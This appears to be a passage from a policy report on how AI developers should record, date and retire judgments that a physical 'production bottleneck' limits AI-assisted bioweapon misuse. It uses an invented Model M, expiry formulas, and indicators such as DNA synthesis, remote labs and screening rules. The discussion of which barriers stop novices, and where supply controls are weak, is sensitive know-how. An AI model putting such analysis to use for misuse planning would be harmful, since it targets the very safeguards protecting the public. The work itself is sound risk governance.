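| Barrier | Production only. The estimate assumes that acquisition and use always succeed. |
| Evidence and date | Laboratory trial, August 2026: 4 of 400 novices completed production with Model M, and 4 of 400 without it. Planning test, September 2026. |
| Load-bearing assumptions | (1) Fewer than 5 in 100 novices can complete production by any route. (2) Model M gives no significant help with production. (3) Attempts stay as rare as they were when the developer chose the 0.03 limit. |
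| Conditions that end the judgment | Assumption 1 or 3 fails, or Model M's help with production brings its total gain above 0.03. |
| Indicators | (1) New trials with novices, and the price and availability of equipment and services. (2) Tests of Model M as a laboratory coach, with up-to-date tools. (3) Official assessments of the threat. |
| Owner | The developer's head of safety, who has the authority to restrict the model. An outside laboratory group monitors assumption 1. |
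| Expiry date | 1 April 2027 |
| If it lapses | The developer switches users to a restricted version until it has completed a new assessment. |

As the evidence entry shows, supporting the claim takes a large trial. This invented trial has about five times as many participants as the real one by Hong and colleagues. With 4 successes in 400, the 95% interval goes up to about 2.5%, well below 5%. In the real trial, the interval for people with only the internet was about 3% to 15%, so the true rate could have been on either side of a 5% limit. Even if every novice failed, a trial would need about 75 of them to bring the top of the interval just below 5%. A developer without a large enough trial could use expert estimates instead, but should say so in the evidence entry.

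The owner needs enough authority to act on bad news. Buhl and colleagues recommend that different parts of a company write and review a safety case, so the head of safety shouldn't be the only person to check the record. Dewar and colleagues would have an organisation's leaders decide which assumptions the planners may drop from a long list. Otherwise, someone could remove an inconvenient assumption just to keep the document short.

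For safety cases, Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe unless someone argues convincingly that it is safe. When the judgment on Model M lapses, the developer no longer has a current argument. The model may still be safe, but the developer has to show that again. If a lapse had no consequence, the developer would have little reason to renew the judgment on time.

Assumption-based planning also includes actions to take before an assumption fails. A shaping action is meant to keep the assumption true, or occasionally to make it fail if that would be better. For Model M, the developer might help laboratory services improve their checks on customers. A hedging action prepares for the assumption to fail anyway, for example by building the restricted version of Model M in advance.

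Dewar and colleagues decide what can wait by asking whether there will be a warning and whether it will come early enough to act on. If there will be no warning, they ask whether the organisation could act quickly enough after the failure. If the developer needs three months to build a restricted version and expects only one month's warning, it should start building now. Once that version exists, switching users to it can wait for the warning, provided the developer still controls access.

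### What a reviewer can conclude a year later

Suppose the developer had instead written, "Production remains the main bottleneck, so Model M provides no meaningful uplift." In October 2027, a reviewer reads this and looks into what has happened since. The table takes each finding separately and shows what the reviewer could conclude from each version.

| What the reviewer finds | With the vague verdict | With the record |
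|---|---|---|
| Nobody has renewed the judgment | It had no expiry date, so the developer can still cite it | It lapsed on 1 April 2027 |
| 3 in 100 novices now complete production | Production still looks like the bottleneck | The gain is 0.018, so the developer could renew the judgment |
| 8 in 100 novices now complete production | Production still looks like the bottleneck, since 92 in 100 fail | The gain is 0.048, so the claim is false |
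| 30 in 100 trained biologists complete production | The verdict may or may not have covered them | The claim never covered them, so they need a separate record |
| Another company's model can coach novices in the laboratory | Model M is the same, so it is unclear whether this matters | It could make assumption 1 false, so someone needs to estimate the new success rate |

The reviewer and the developer could argue indefinitely about the word "main" in the vague verdict. The record would still leave room to disagree about whether the true rate was 3% or 8%, but a better trial could settle that.

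### Common mistakes

Some assumptions are too general to be shown false. "Physical barriers will remain significant" is one, because nobody has said what would count as an insignificant barrier. A reviewer can test for this by asking the developer what result would show the assumption to be false.

Dewar and colleagues retell an example from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic. The investment depended on gas prices staying high, and Shell's planners saw that this depended partly on an informal agreement among European countries to keep at least 65% of their market closed to Soviet oil and gas. The planners could then watch for political changes that might end the agreement, and they identified possible reformers, including Mikhail Gorbachev. They would have learned much less by watching for a general change in "market conditions".

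Another mistake is to name one barrier when the judgment depends on several. Suppose production really succeeds with probability 0.2, but only 1 in 20 misusers can acquire what they need. Model M's gain is then 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.006, the same as in the record. If the developer lists production as the only barrier, nobody will be watching acquisition. If acquisition then became easy, the gain would rise to 0.12, four times the limit, without any change in the production indicators. The developer can catch this mistake by setting each stage's probability to 1 in turn, leaving the others unchanged. If the claim no longer holds, the judgment relies on that stage as a barrier.

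Developers can also lose the date of a judgment when they carry it over from an earlier model. Dewar describes how organisations forget the assumptions behind a successful plan once these become part of normal procedure. The assumptions may even become impossible to challenge, because everyone accepts them.

For example, suppose the developer releases Model N in February 2027, finds that it is no better than Model M at helping with production, and reuses the earlier verdict. The new document is dated February 2027, but the trial behind it is from August 2026. If the developer then reuses Model N's verdict for Model O, a reader may have to go back through two documents to find out how old the laboratory evidence is. Anthropic reasoned similarly about Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, relying on its conclusion about the more capable Opus 5.5, although those models are close together in time.

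Inheriting a judgment can save a lot of unnecessary testing. But Model N's record should keep the August 2026 date for the trial and link to Model M's record. The judgment on Model N should expire no later than the one on Model M, unless the developer has collected new laboratory evidence. If anything reopens the judgment on Model M, the developer should also reopen the judgments on Models N and O. A related rule in UL 4600 requires vehicle manufacturers to link indicator data to the product version it came from.

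### What to publish and what to keep confidential

A published list of conditions could help misusers if it named the particular services or techniques that would make production easy. That is a good reason to withhold those details, but it doesn't apply to most of the record. Hong and colleagues have already published success rates for novices, so a misuser would learn little from reading that a judgment depends on fewer than 5 in 100 novices succeeding.

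The developer could publish the claim, the type of actor it covers, the broad production stage it treats as a barrier, and the age of the evidence. It could also publish the general conditions that would end the judgment, its owner, its expiry date, and what happens when it expires. The confidential part would contain detailed test results, the particular products and services being monitored, and any known weaknesses. If a numerical limit seemed too revealing, the developer could keep it confidential and publish only whether anyone had found that the limit had been crossed.

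A developer could use confidential fields to hide a weak argument or quietly change a condition after it had been met, so an independent reviewer should see the whole record. Buhl and colleagues note that the public may find it hard to tell whether regulators are reviewing confidential safety cases properly, and suggest that regulators explain their decisions or let someone audit them. The developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of the confidential part, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. The expiry date should always be public, because it lets anyone see when the judgment has lapsed and doesn't help anyone misuse the AI.

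## Choosing the expiry date

The developer of Model M recorded an expiry date of 1 April 2027 without giving a reason for it. If no reason is needed, a developer could choose a date because it falls after a product launch. It is better to base the date on how soon the bottleneck might be overcome and how large a chance of relying on a false judgment the developer will accept.

### Calculating a date

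The simplest assumption is that the bottleneck, as long as it still holds, is equally likely to fall in any month. If r is the yearly rate of failure, the chance that the bottleneck still holds after t years is exp(−rt). The developer chooses a tolerance e, the largest acceptable chance that the judgment becomes false before it expires. Setting 1 − exp(−rT) equal to e gives the time to expiry in years:

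T = −ln(1 − e) / r

Engineers use this formula for equipment that fails at a constant rate. Here it is only an illustration, and the inputs for Model M are invented.

Suppose experts think there is a 50% chance that the bottleneck will fall within five years. The rate is then ln 2 / 5, or 0.139 a year. With a tolerance of 5%, T is 0.0513 / 0.139 = 0.37 years, or about 4.4 months. T is much shorter than the five-year median because a constant rate of 0.139 gives a 13% chance of failure in the first year alone, which is already above the 5% tolerance.

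The table gives the time to expiry in months for other inputs.

| Median time until the bottleneck falls | 1% tolerance | 5% tolerance | 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 5 years | 0.9 | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| 10 years | 1.7 | 8.9 | 18.2 |
| 20 years | 3.5 | 17.8 | 36.5 |

The time to expiry should be counted from the date of the laboratory evidence. If Model M's laboratory trial ended on 31 August 2026, the chance of failure reaches 5% in mid-January 2027. By 1 April, seven months after the trial, it is about 8%. The developer could defend an expiry date of 1 April by accepting the 8% chance or by arguing that the median time to failure is about eight years, but it should record which justification it is using.

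### What the tolerance means

The tolerance applies to one interval at a time. Renewing the judgment every 4.4 months doesn't make the bottleneck less likely to fall, and the chance that it falls within five years is still 50%. Shorter intervals reduce how long the developer keeps relying on the judgment after the bottleneck has fallen. If it falls at a random point in the interval, that time averages about two months with renewals every 4.4 months and about six months with yearly renewals.

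Measurement laboratories face a similar choice when they decide how often to recalibrate their equipment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives reliability targets for these intervals in *Good Measurement Practice for Assignment and Adjustment of Calibration Intervals* (2019). The target is 99% for a component that contributes more than 25% of a measurement's uncertainty, and 95% for one that contributes between 1% and 25%. These targets correspond roughly to tolerances of 1% and 5%. The judgment about Model M rests on the estimate of production success, so by analogy that estimate belongs in the stricter class. But a 1% tolerance with a five-year median would mean a new assessment every month, and nobody can repeat a trial with novices that often.

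A developer could instead start from the harm that a false judgment might do. Righetti puts the difference between the baseline and the scenario with AI help in the laboratory and in planning at 12,000 expected deaths a year. This is an average over a small chance of a very large epidemic. If a false judgment on Model M cost that much, the results for a five-year median would be roughly as follows:

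- With renewals every 4.4 months, the judgment would be false for about 2.5% of the time on average, at a cost of about 300 expected deaths a year.
- With yearly renewals, it would be false for about 6.6% of the time, at a cost of about 800.

A single model would probably account for far fewer deaths, because a misuser could turn to other models. Righetti's estimates are also very uncertain, and the calculation assumes that each review would detect that the bottleneck had fallen. The trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Still, preventing even five deaths, a hundredth of the difference between 300 and 800, could justify paying for more frequent reviews.

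Other estimates suggest that losing the barrier would raise the risk by less. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked forecasters to imagine that a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The forecasters' median estimate for the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

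A developer with effective safeguards can accept a higher tolerance than one that relies on the bottleneck alone, because safeguards would limit the risk if the bottleneck disappeared. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed experts about a future in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert thought this would raise the annual risk of a large epidemic from 0.3% to 1.25%. With safeguards that stop users from getting around a model's restrictions, and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%.

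### If the rate rises over time

A constant failure rate may be wrong for laboratories. If automation is improving steadily, the bottleneck may be fairly unlikely to fail this year and much more likely to fail in three years. A Weibull distribution with a shape parameter of 2 describes this case, because its failure rate grows in proportion to time.

With the same five-year median, the chance that the bottleneck still holds after t years is now exp(−0.693 × (t/5)²). The 5% date moves out to about 16 months. If a review then finds that the bottleneck still holds, the next interval is only about 7 months, because the rate has risen, and the one after that is about 5 months.

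Some calibration laboratories do the opposite. OIML, the international organisation for legal metrology, lists a "staircase" method among its ways of reviewing calibration intervals, in which an instrument that passes its check can go longer before the next one. That makes sense if a pass is evidence that the instrument is stable. For Model M it would be dangerous, because the intervals would lengthen as the failure rate rose.

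The two versions have the same median but give first dates almost a year apart, so a median alone is not enough to choose a date. The 5% date depends on the earliest part of the forecast, so the developer should ask experts directly for the date by which they see a 5% chance that the bottleneck will have fallen. Their answers will be rough, because people find small probabilities hard to judge, but with the formula this part of the forecast is only a guess based on the median.

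If nobody knows whether the rate is rising, assuming a constant rate is more cautious for the first expiry date. It isn't always more cautious for later dates, because the rising rate overtakes the constant one after two and a half years.

### If someone is watching

So far the calculation has assumed that nobody notices a fallen bottleneck until the judgment expires. If monitoring would catch 80% of failures promptly and the developer would act on them at once, only the other 20% count towards the tolerance, so the expiry date solves 0.2 × (1 − exp(−rT)) = 0.05. The chance that the bottleneck falls before the expiry date can then reach 25%. With a constant failure rate and a five-year median, T is about 2.1 years.

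This is a large extension to base on a number that nobody has measured. If the monitoring actually catches only 40% of failures, the chance of relying on a false judgment by that date is 15%, three times the tolerance. If the developer claims to catch 95% or more, the equation has no solution, so the judgment would never expire.

A long interval also gives an undetected failure more time to do harm. The tolerance is 5% whether the date is 4.4 months away without monitoring or 2.1 years away with it, but in the second case a failure that the monitors missed could go unnoticed for up to two years. Capping the interval, for example at one year, would deal with both problems. With 80% detection and a one-year cap, the chance of an undetected failure is about 2.6%.

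### Time to reassess and respond

The developer has to start the new assessment before the old one expires. If reassessing and responding takes three months, and Model M stays in full service meanwhile, that work has to begin three months before the computed date. If that date is at 4.4 months, the work has to begin after about six weeks.

Laboratory trials are often too slow to inform a judgment before it expires. Hong and colleagues finished their trial on 22 August 2025 and dated their paper 18 February 2026. A judgment set to expire 4.4 months after the trial ended would have lapsed in early January, six weeks before the results were public. A developer that commissions its own trial could see the results sooner, but it would also need time to prepare the trial. In METR's account of the trial by Hong and colleagues, Righetti writes that it took a team of four more than a year of dedicated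 work.

Righetti concludes that a trial for every release is infeasible and proposes running trials separately from releases, about twice a year, to check the quicker tests that developers run on each new model. Ho and Berg suggested a similar interval. With a constant rate and a five-year median, six months corresponds to a tolerance of about 6.7%. Righetti also raises the possibility of a continuous trial, with new participants joining as new models appear. This would suit short expiry dates because some of the evidence would always be recent. Most of the costs are fixed, and adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place.

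Righetti limits the proposal to releases that a developer can meaningfully reverse. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can tighten safeguards later. But recent filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so Righetti wants developers to have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed.

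If the response takes longer than the whole interval, as an eight-month trial would with a 4.4-month interval, the developer can't finish it in time even by starting on the first day. The developer then has to find faster evidence, argue openly for a higher tolerance, or serve the restricted version until the trial is done. Moving the expiry date to fit the trial would hide the problem. NIST similarly lists lack of funding, loss of competent staff, and failure to track due dates as inadequate reasons for adjusting a calibration interval.

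### Where the rate comes from

The rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Expert forecasts are one source for it. Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the trial by Hong and colleagues. After learning its results, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

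Suppose a judgment would fail once that figure reached 10%. A straight line between the two median forecasts gets there in 2029, which suggests a median of about three years from 2026 and a 5% date of less than three months. But the forecasters disagreed. The upper quartile of their forecasts rises from 7.5% to 15% and would cross 10% in 2027, while the lower quartile only reaches 8% by 2030. (This is a rough reading, because the forecasters predicted success rates rather than the date of a failure.)

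Their earlier forecasts were also far off. Before seeing the results, they gave a median forecast of 27% for the AI group in 2025, but the actual figure was 5.2%. The median superforecaster forecast 16% and the median virologist 40%. Anyone relying on these forecasts would have concluded that a 10% barrier had already fallen.

Forecasters have made the opposite mistake about written tests. Most participants in the survey by Williams and colleagues thought that no AI model would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The error about novices is more relevant to a production bottleneck, but it comes from a single trial, which is too little evidence to assume that forecasters will always expect laboratory barriers to be overcome sooner than they are.

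The other source is the historical record. If nobody has seen the bottleneck fail in 20 years and the failure rate is constant, the record only rules out rates above about 0.15 a year at the usual 95% level. A rate of 0.15 is slightly higher than the rate for Model M and gives a 5% date of about four months. The record is also weak evidence about the next few years if AI has recently changed what novices can do.

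Disagreement among experts should usually bring the date forward. If half of them give a median of two years and the other half give 20 years, the developer should work out the chance of failure under each view and average those chances, which puts the 5% date 3.3 months away. Averaging the medians instead gives 11 years and a 5% date almost 10 months away. That is too late, because most of the early risk comes from the possibility that the first group is right.

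Discussion may not settle the matter. Righetti points out that experts have reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism and laboratory accidents even when they used similar models. The developer should therefore publish the expiry date for several medians and tolerances, as in the table above, and mark the one it chose. A reader who disagrees with the five-year median can then see how much a different median would change the expiry date.

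### Fixed dates, computed dates and events

Because the rate is so uncertain, a developer might prefer to skip the calculation and review every judgment once a year. A fixed interval is easy to plan for and easy for outsiders to check, and it removes the temptation to choose a convenient rate. AASHTO re:source, which works with laboratories that test construction materials, lists similar advantages of borrowing calibration intervals from someone else: the hard work is already done, and the staff may need little expertise. But the borrower must have a tolerance for risk similar to the source's, and may not know when to change the interval.

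For Model M, a yearly interval with no monitoring means a 13% chance of failure before the next review. That may be acceptable, but the developer wouldn't know the figure without calculating it. The main advantage of computing a date, even from poor inputs, is that it shows what the developer has to believe for the interval to be reasonable. For example, a yearly interval fits a 5% tolerance only if the median time to failure is at least 13 years.

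A purely event-driven system has no expiry dates, so the developer reviews the judgment only when something happens, such as the launch of a new laboratory service or a surprising trial result. This wastes little effort in quiet periods and can respond to a sudden change well before a yearly review would, but it also produces false alarms and depends on somebody noticing the event. If monitoring catches 80% of failures, there is a 10% chance that within five years the bottleneck will have failed without anyone noticing, and nothing would then require the developer to review the judgment.

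NIST doesn't let laboratories rely on this approach alone. It doesn't accept a calibration policy of "as needed" without further conditions. Its example of an acceptable policy is to recalibrate every year, or less often if the data show that the equipment is stable, but at least every five years.

A bottleneck judgment could work in much the same way. A computed date with a cap sets the latest time for a review, and events can only make the review earlier. A new developer with no good estimate of the rate could start with a short fixed interval. For cast-iron weights, NIST recommends six months until there are enough data to show that they are stable.

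### How NIST retires cryptographic algorithms

Computer security has a close precedent for setting an expiry date before something fails. NIST announces years in advance when it will stop approving an encryption or signature algorithm, because the algorithm is safe only while attackers lack the computing power to break it. The algorithm stays the same while attackers' computers improve, much as Model M stays the same while laboratories improve.

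NIST had planned to disallow public-key schemes with 112 bits of security, a measure of how much work it takes to break them, on 1 January 2031. It now intends to deprecate signature schemes at this level after 2030 and disallow them after 2035, according to text that NAESB, an energy standards board, has reproduced from NIST's draft report on the move to quantum-resistant algorithms, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*. Encryption Consulting, a security company, explains that users may still use a deprecated algorithm with restrictions, while a disallowed one is no longer approved.

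A two-step expiry would also suit bottleneck judgments. After the earlier date, the developer could keep serving Model M but couldn't reuse the judgment for a new model. After the later date, it would also have to restrict Model M. This would prevent the developer from relying on old laboratory evidence for new releases while it worked on a reassessment.

NIST moved the final date because organisations needed time to switch to new algorithms, not because the old ones had turned out to be safer. The delay was reasonable, but it shows that even a respected institution's published date can slip when users aren't ready. If the developer of Model M postpones its date, it should say whether it has new evidence about laboratories or just needs more time. If it just needs more time, the chance of relying on a false judgment goes up, and the developer should publish the new probability.

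The comparison fails because there is no unit for measuring the difficulty of laboratory work. That difficulty depends on who is trying and what help they have, whereas cryptographers can estimate how many operations the best known method needs to break an algorithm and compare that with the available computing power. NIST also works with dates ten years away, and users can move to replacement algorithms that do the same job. A restricted version of Model M would be less useful to legitimate users, so the developer has more reason to delay the switch.

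### The sell-by date of a policy

Water managers have to make long-term plans without knowing how fast the climate will change. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) proposes a method for this that builds partly on the assumption-based planning of Dewar and colleagues. In this method, an action reaches its adaptation tipping point when it stops meeting its objectives. The time when this happens is the action's sell-by date.

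The sell-by date depends on the scenario. A dike that is high enough for 60 years if the sea rises slowly may be high enough for only 40 if it rises quickly. Planners simulate an action under many scenarios and look at the spread of dates. Haasnoot and colleagues say the exact date isn't important as long as it is roughly right, for example 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

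They tried the method on the lower Rhine delta in the Netherlands, where planners have to prevent floods and provide enough fresh water. They estimated that the current plan would be good enough for about 30 years, and that improvements could add about 10 more. They then drew a map, similar to a metro map, showing which actions could take over when another reached its sell-by date. They made many simplifying assumptions and describe the case as an illustration and a first tentative test, so it isn't evidence that the method leads to better decisions.

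Two of their ideas transfer well. The developer of Model M can give a range of dates, each with the scenario that would lead to it. The judgment might last a few months if low-cost automated services spread quickly, or two years if they stay rare. The developer can also decide in advance what comes after each date, as it did with the restricted version in Model M's record.

Using the median or quartile of the sell-by dates, as Haasnoot and colleagues do in their maps, would be a mistake for Model M. At the median, there is a 50% chance that the judgment has already become false. At the earlier quartile, which is 2.1 years away if the rate is constant and the median is five years, the chance is still 25%.

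Water planners also know far more about their subject. In their example, a date 50 years away has a margin of 10 years either way, while reasonable medians for a laboratory bottleneck could differ by a factor of ten. Planners can also correct a bad sell-by date as they go because they can measure the level of a lake or the sea every day, whereas the developer of Model M has only indirect signs.

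## Laboratory indicators and the levels that trigger a review

The developer of Model M has to use trial results, prices, new laboratory services and similar signs to infer whether the production bottleneck still holds. Many of these signs would look alarming in almost any year because biology keeps advancing, so the developer needs the ones that would change if its own assumption about the bottleneck failed.

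The assumption recorded for Model M is that fewer than 5 in 100 novices can complete production by any route. To test a proposed indicator, the developer can imagine one world in which this assumption has become false and another in which biology has advanced a lot but novices fail as often as before. A useful indicator would give different readings in the two worlds.

The number of AI tools for biology wouldn't indicate whether the production bottleneck had eased. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 such tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. That growth could happen whether or not the bottleneck had eased, because better designs don't make laboratory work easier. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* notes that someone would still have to synthesise and evaluate an AI-generated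 design to learn whether it had any practical use.

The Bio Capabilities Index is more relevant. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how this index combines an AI model's results on several tests, from laboratory troubleshooting to writing code for laboratory machines, into one score. It could help the developer notice that a rival's model had become better at coaching people through laboratory work. But nobody does laboratory work in these tests, and a reader of the article asked how anyone could prove that a higher-scoring model makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory. Some newer models also score below older ones in the same family because they refuse more of the risky questions, so scores can fall while ability rises.

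### From a list of developments to if-then rules

*Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (US National Academies, 2018) listed the bottlenecks for each capability it considered and the developments to monitor as signs that those bottlenecks were weakening. For example, one bottleneck was the difficulty of producing chemicals on a large scale, and the development to monitor was better industrial productivity. The report also marked developments that commercial demand would probably drive, which is useful because companies often announce their plans in advance. The National Academies called the analysis "a snapshot in time" and thought it impossible to predict precisely when the developments would happen.

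A bottleneck judgment depends on how many people can do something, but most of the list concerns whether anyone can. The 2018 report described the technology and knowledge behind its greatest concerns as "readily available to a wide array of actors". Yet seven years later, most novices still failed in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) recommended an "if-then" strategy: if someone collects a certain dataset, watch for a certain capability, and if that capability appears, watch for a certain output. Crossing a threshold fixed in advance would trigger a risk assessment. The report treated the availability of good data as a leading indicator, because developers need the data before they can train the model.

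The examples in that recommendation all concern datasets and design models, though. The National Academies wrote that AI biological models don't affect the bottleneck in physical production, and left general chatbots out of the study. But they listed better AI-driven automated laboratories among four developments to monitor. A developer who copied only the example rules could miss a change in production.

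The if-then form still works for Model M. If untrained outside customers start completing routine work through a remote laboratory, the developer commissions a trial with novices. If more than 3 in 100 of the novices complete production, the developer reopens the judgment.

### Trials with novices

A repeat of the trial by Hong and colleagues would be the most direct indicator, because it would count the people who finish. It could also help explain any change in the results. If the internet-only group improves, the work has probably become easier or the free teaching materials have got better. If only the AI group improves, the models are the more likely cause.

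If the organisers reuse the 2025 kits to keep the results comparable, they can't detect improvements in kits. If they instead buy whatever a beginner would buy in 2027, they won't know whether a higher success rate comes from the kits or from different participants. They could test both sets of kits with participants from the same pool, but this would cost more.

Chan and colleagues recommend measuring information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately, and reporting the results for each type of user. Separate measures could show that part of the work was getting easier before many more people completed all of it. Even if novices showed no improvement, groups that pool their skills or insiders who already have laboratory access might.

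### The price and availability of synthetic DNA

Chan and colleagues write that DNA synthesis used to be concentrated in specialised facilities but is now widely accessible through commercial providers and, increasingly, benchtop machines. Suppliers' price lists are the best public source on cost, as published trends can be badly out of date. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) still gives a 15-month halving time for prices, taken from a 2009 source. At that rate, prices would have fallen about 7,000-fold between 2009 and 2025, but suppliers' prices have fallen far less.

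Even an accurate price can be a misleading indicator of risk. The novices in that trial got their materials for free, so cost wasn't what stopped most of them. Cheaper materials would matter more to trained people who can do the work but can't afford the materials now.

The launch of a new benchtop machine is a clearer trigger than a gradual fall in price because it has a date. The National Academies recommend monitoring these machines and involving biosecurity experts before a company launches one. The developer of Model M should ask how much of the task a new machine takes over. If beginners still have to do all the other steps by hand, their success rate may hardly change.

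### Remote and automated laboratories

Laboratory indicators have changed the most since 2025. Counting robots would reveal little because laboratory automation is old. R&D World's *The self-driving lab* dates the first such system, a blood analyser, to the 1950s. In their 2025 report, the National Academies described automated synthetic biology facilities as expensive, usually built for one application, and dependent on a lot of human input. They regarded fully self-driving laboratories as a future capability.

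AI systems have since taken over more of the control. Chan and colleagues report three laboratory experiments in which scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high directed a robot to assemble DNA correctly. All the AI agents in the study also did better than the median expert on laboratory automation tasks. These results are significant, but they come from systems that researchers set up and don't show that a novice could get the same result.

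Some researchers grade laboratories by autonomy, as engineers do with self-driving cars. At level three and above, a laboratory can design, build and test something and learn from the result without a person linking the steps. The grade describes how little the laboratory depends on its own staff, but Model M's developer needs to know how much a customer has to understand. A service with a low autonomy grade could undermine the risk judgment if its technicians did the skilled work for anyone who paid, while a highly autonomous laboratory might not affect it if only experts could give it usable instructions.

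A better indicator would be the least experienced outside customer who has completed routine, harmless work through a commercial service, along with the service's price and its checks on customers. No public register collects this information, so the developer would have to piece it together from research papers, providers' terms and its own enquiries. Papers can be slow to appear. OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025, was 17 months old when Chan and colleagues published their review.

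### The training that routine work requires

If people need less practice to do ordinary laboratory tasks, the skill barrier is falling, even when prices and services stay the same. This is probably the best early sign of the five, but it has the worst public data. Hong and colleagues recorded how long novices took to succeed at each task, which gives one measurement from 2025. Chan and colleagues describe CRISPR-GPT, an AI system that guides gene-editing experiments and has helped junior researchers complete them successfully. Junior researchers aren't novices, so the result is only loosely relevant to Model M.

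Course lengths and job requirements are easy to find but change slowly. A university may keep a ten-week practical course long after a new kit has made half of it unnecessary, and employers may ask for more experience than the work needs.

The developer could instead pay an outside laboratory to give a new group of beginners the same harmless task every six months. The laboratory would record how many hours they practised before succeeding alone, and how often a supervisor had to correct them. The test could mislead if the task became easier but the hardest part of production didn't.

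### Controls on supply

The other indicators mostly warn of a weaker barrier, but controls on suppliers can make it stronger. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* explains that an order for synthetic DNA shows both what someone wants and who is asking. Checks on orders can therefore make misuse harder while interfering less with ordinary research. (IFP is the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.)

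The best public sources are the rules. The National Academies describe an April 2024 US framework that requires federally funded researchers to buy from providers that check both orders and customers. The framework followed from a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, two months before the National Academies published their report. Revoking the order didn't by itself cancel the framework, but anyone relying on such a control has to keep checking its legal basis.

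Rules can also give false reassurance if companies don't follow them or regulators don't enforce them. The share of orders that suppliers check would be a better measure, ideally from an independent audit that publishes only the overall figure.

Stronger controls wouldn't automatically extend the judgment on Model M. The recorded estimate assumes that acquisition always succeeds, so making acquisition harder wouldn't change it. The developer could revise that assumption, but it would then have to add the controls to the assumptions the judgment depends on and monitor them too.

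The five families differ in how quickly they could warn the developer:

| Indicator | New data | Typical delay | Likelier error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with novices | No fixed schedule | About six months from the last session to publication | Late warning |
| Price and availability of DNA synthesis | Whenever suppliers change prices or launch machines | Days for price lists, years for some published trends | False alarm |
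| Remote and automated laboratories | New papers and services throughout the year | Months to more than a year | False alarm from demonstrations, late warning about commercial use |
| Training for routine work | No regular public source | Possibly years for course lengths, weeks for a commissioned test | Late warning |
| Controls on supply | When rules or audits change | Short for rules, longer for actual practice | False reassurance |

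### Warning levels and action levels

A warning level is a reading that triggers a review, and an action level is one that triggers a change in access, such as moving users to a restricted version of the model. The two levels have to be far enough apart to leave time to measure the change in the indicator, review it and respond.

For Model M, the action level is 5 in 100 novices completing production, because the model's gain then reaches the developer's limit. Suppose trial results take six months to appear and the review and response take three. If the success rate doubles every year, the warning level should be the rate from which it would take nine months to reach 5 in 100:

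5 / 2^(9/12) = 3.0 in 100

This is the 3 in 100 in the rule for Model M. If the rate doubled every six months, the warning level would have to be 1.8 in 100. That is close to the 1 in 100 in Model M's trial, so the developer would need to get evidence faster to avoid frequent false alarms. The forecasts in Parry and colleagues' survey imply a doubling time of about six years and a warning level of 4.6 in 100. Those forecasts were far from the first trial's result, so the developer shouldn't rely on such a narrow gap.

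Most indicators should have only a warning level. A low price or an impressive robot doesn't show how many novices succeed, so it can't justify a restriction by itself. An action level needs evidence about success, usually from a trial or from a review that combines several sources.

### The missing-step problem

A proposal from June 2026 would add intermediate warning levels below the main thresholds that AI companies use for chemical and biological weapons. Its example is Anthropic's judgment that Claude Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, the threshold for help with new weapons, although Anthropic still applied protective measures.

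According to the proposal, an assessor can conclude that a model has crossed such a threshold only with evidence that it can take someone close to a finished weapon, and it would be unethical to test that from start to finish. One missing or uncertain step is enough to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it, so the assessor can dismiss almost any partial result as insufficient. This biases verdicts towards "not crossed" even if everyone acts in good faith.

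A single missing step can justify a risk judgment, and every bottleneck judgment relies on one. The argument goes wrong when an assessor treats an uncertain step as a blocked one, or finds a new missing step whenever the old one is overcome. Model M's record makes these mistakes harder because it names production in advance and gives the level at which the claim fails. If production became easy, the developer couldn't keep the same judgment by saying that acquisition was difficult. It would need a new judgment with its own evidence.

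Under the proposal, the main thresholds would stay as red lines. The intermediate levels would apply to separate steps and use data that a company can collect, such as how quickly participants finish a task or how much human correction they need. The company would fix the levels before seeing the results. If the results reached a level, the company would have to justify not increasing its protections.

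Testing an intermediate task can also require fewer participants than testing for complete success. Suppose 55% of novices now succeed at an intermediate task, about the internet group's success rate at growing cells in the trial by Hong and colleagues. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75%, researchers would need about 90 people in each of two rounds. To detect a rise from 1% to 3% in complete success, they would need about 770 per round. The developer could run the smaller test much more often.

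Progress on one step doesn't always change the overall result. The AI group in the 2025 trial did better at growing cells but not at completing the whole sequence. A trigger level set on cell growth might therefore have been reached without any sign that more people could finish. That would have been a reasonable cause for a review, but a weak reason to restrict a model.

Restrictions can do harm too. The National Academies report that expert researchers working on an mpox vaccine couldn't at first use AlphaFold 3, a tool that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, because its developers had planned to block certain viral designs. The researchers got access after several weeks, but a delay like that could lead to deaths in an outbreak.

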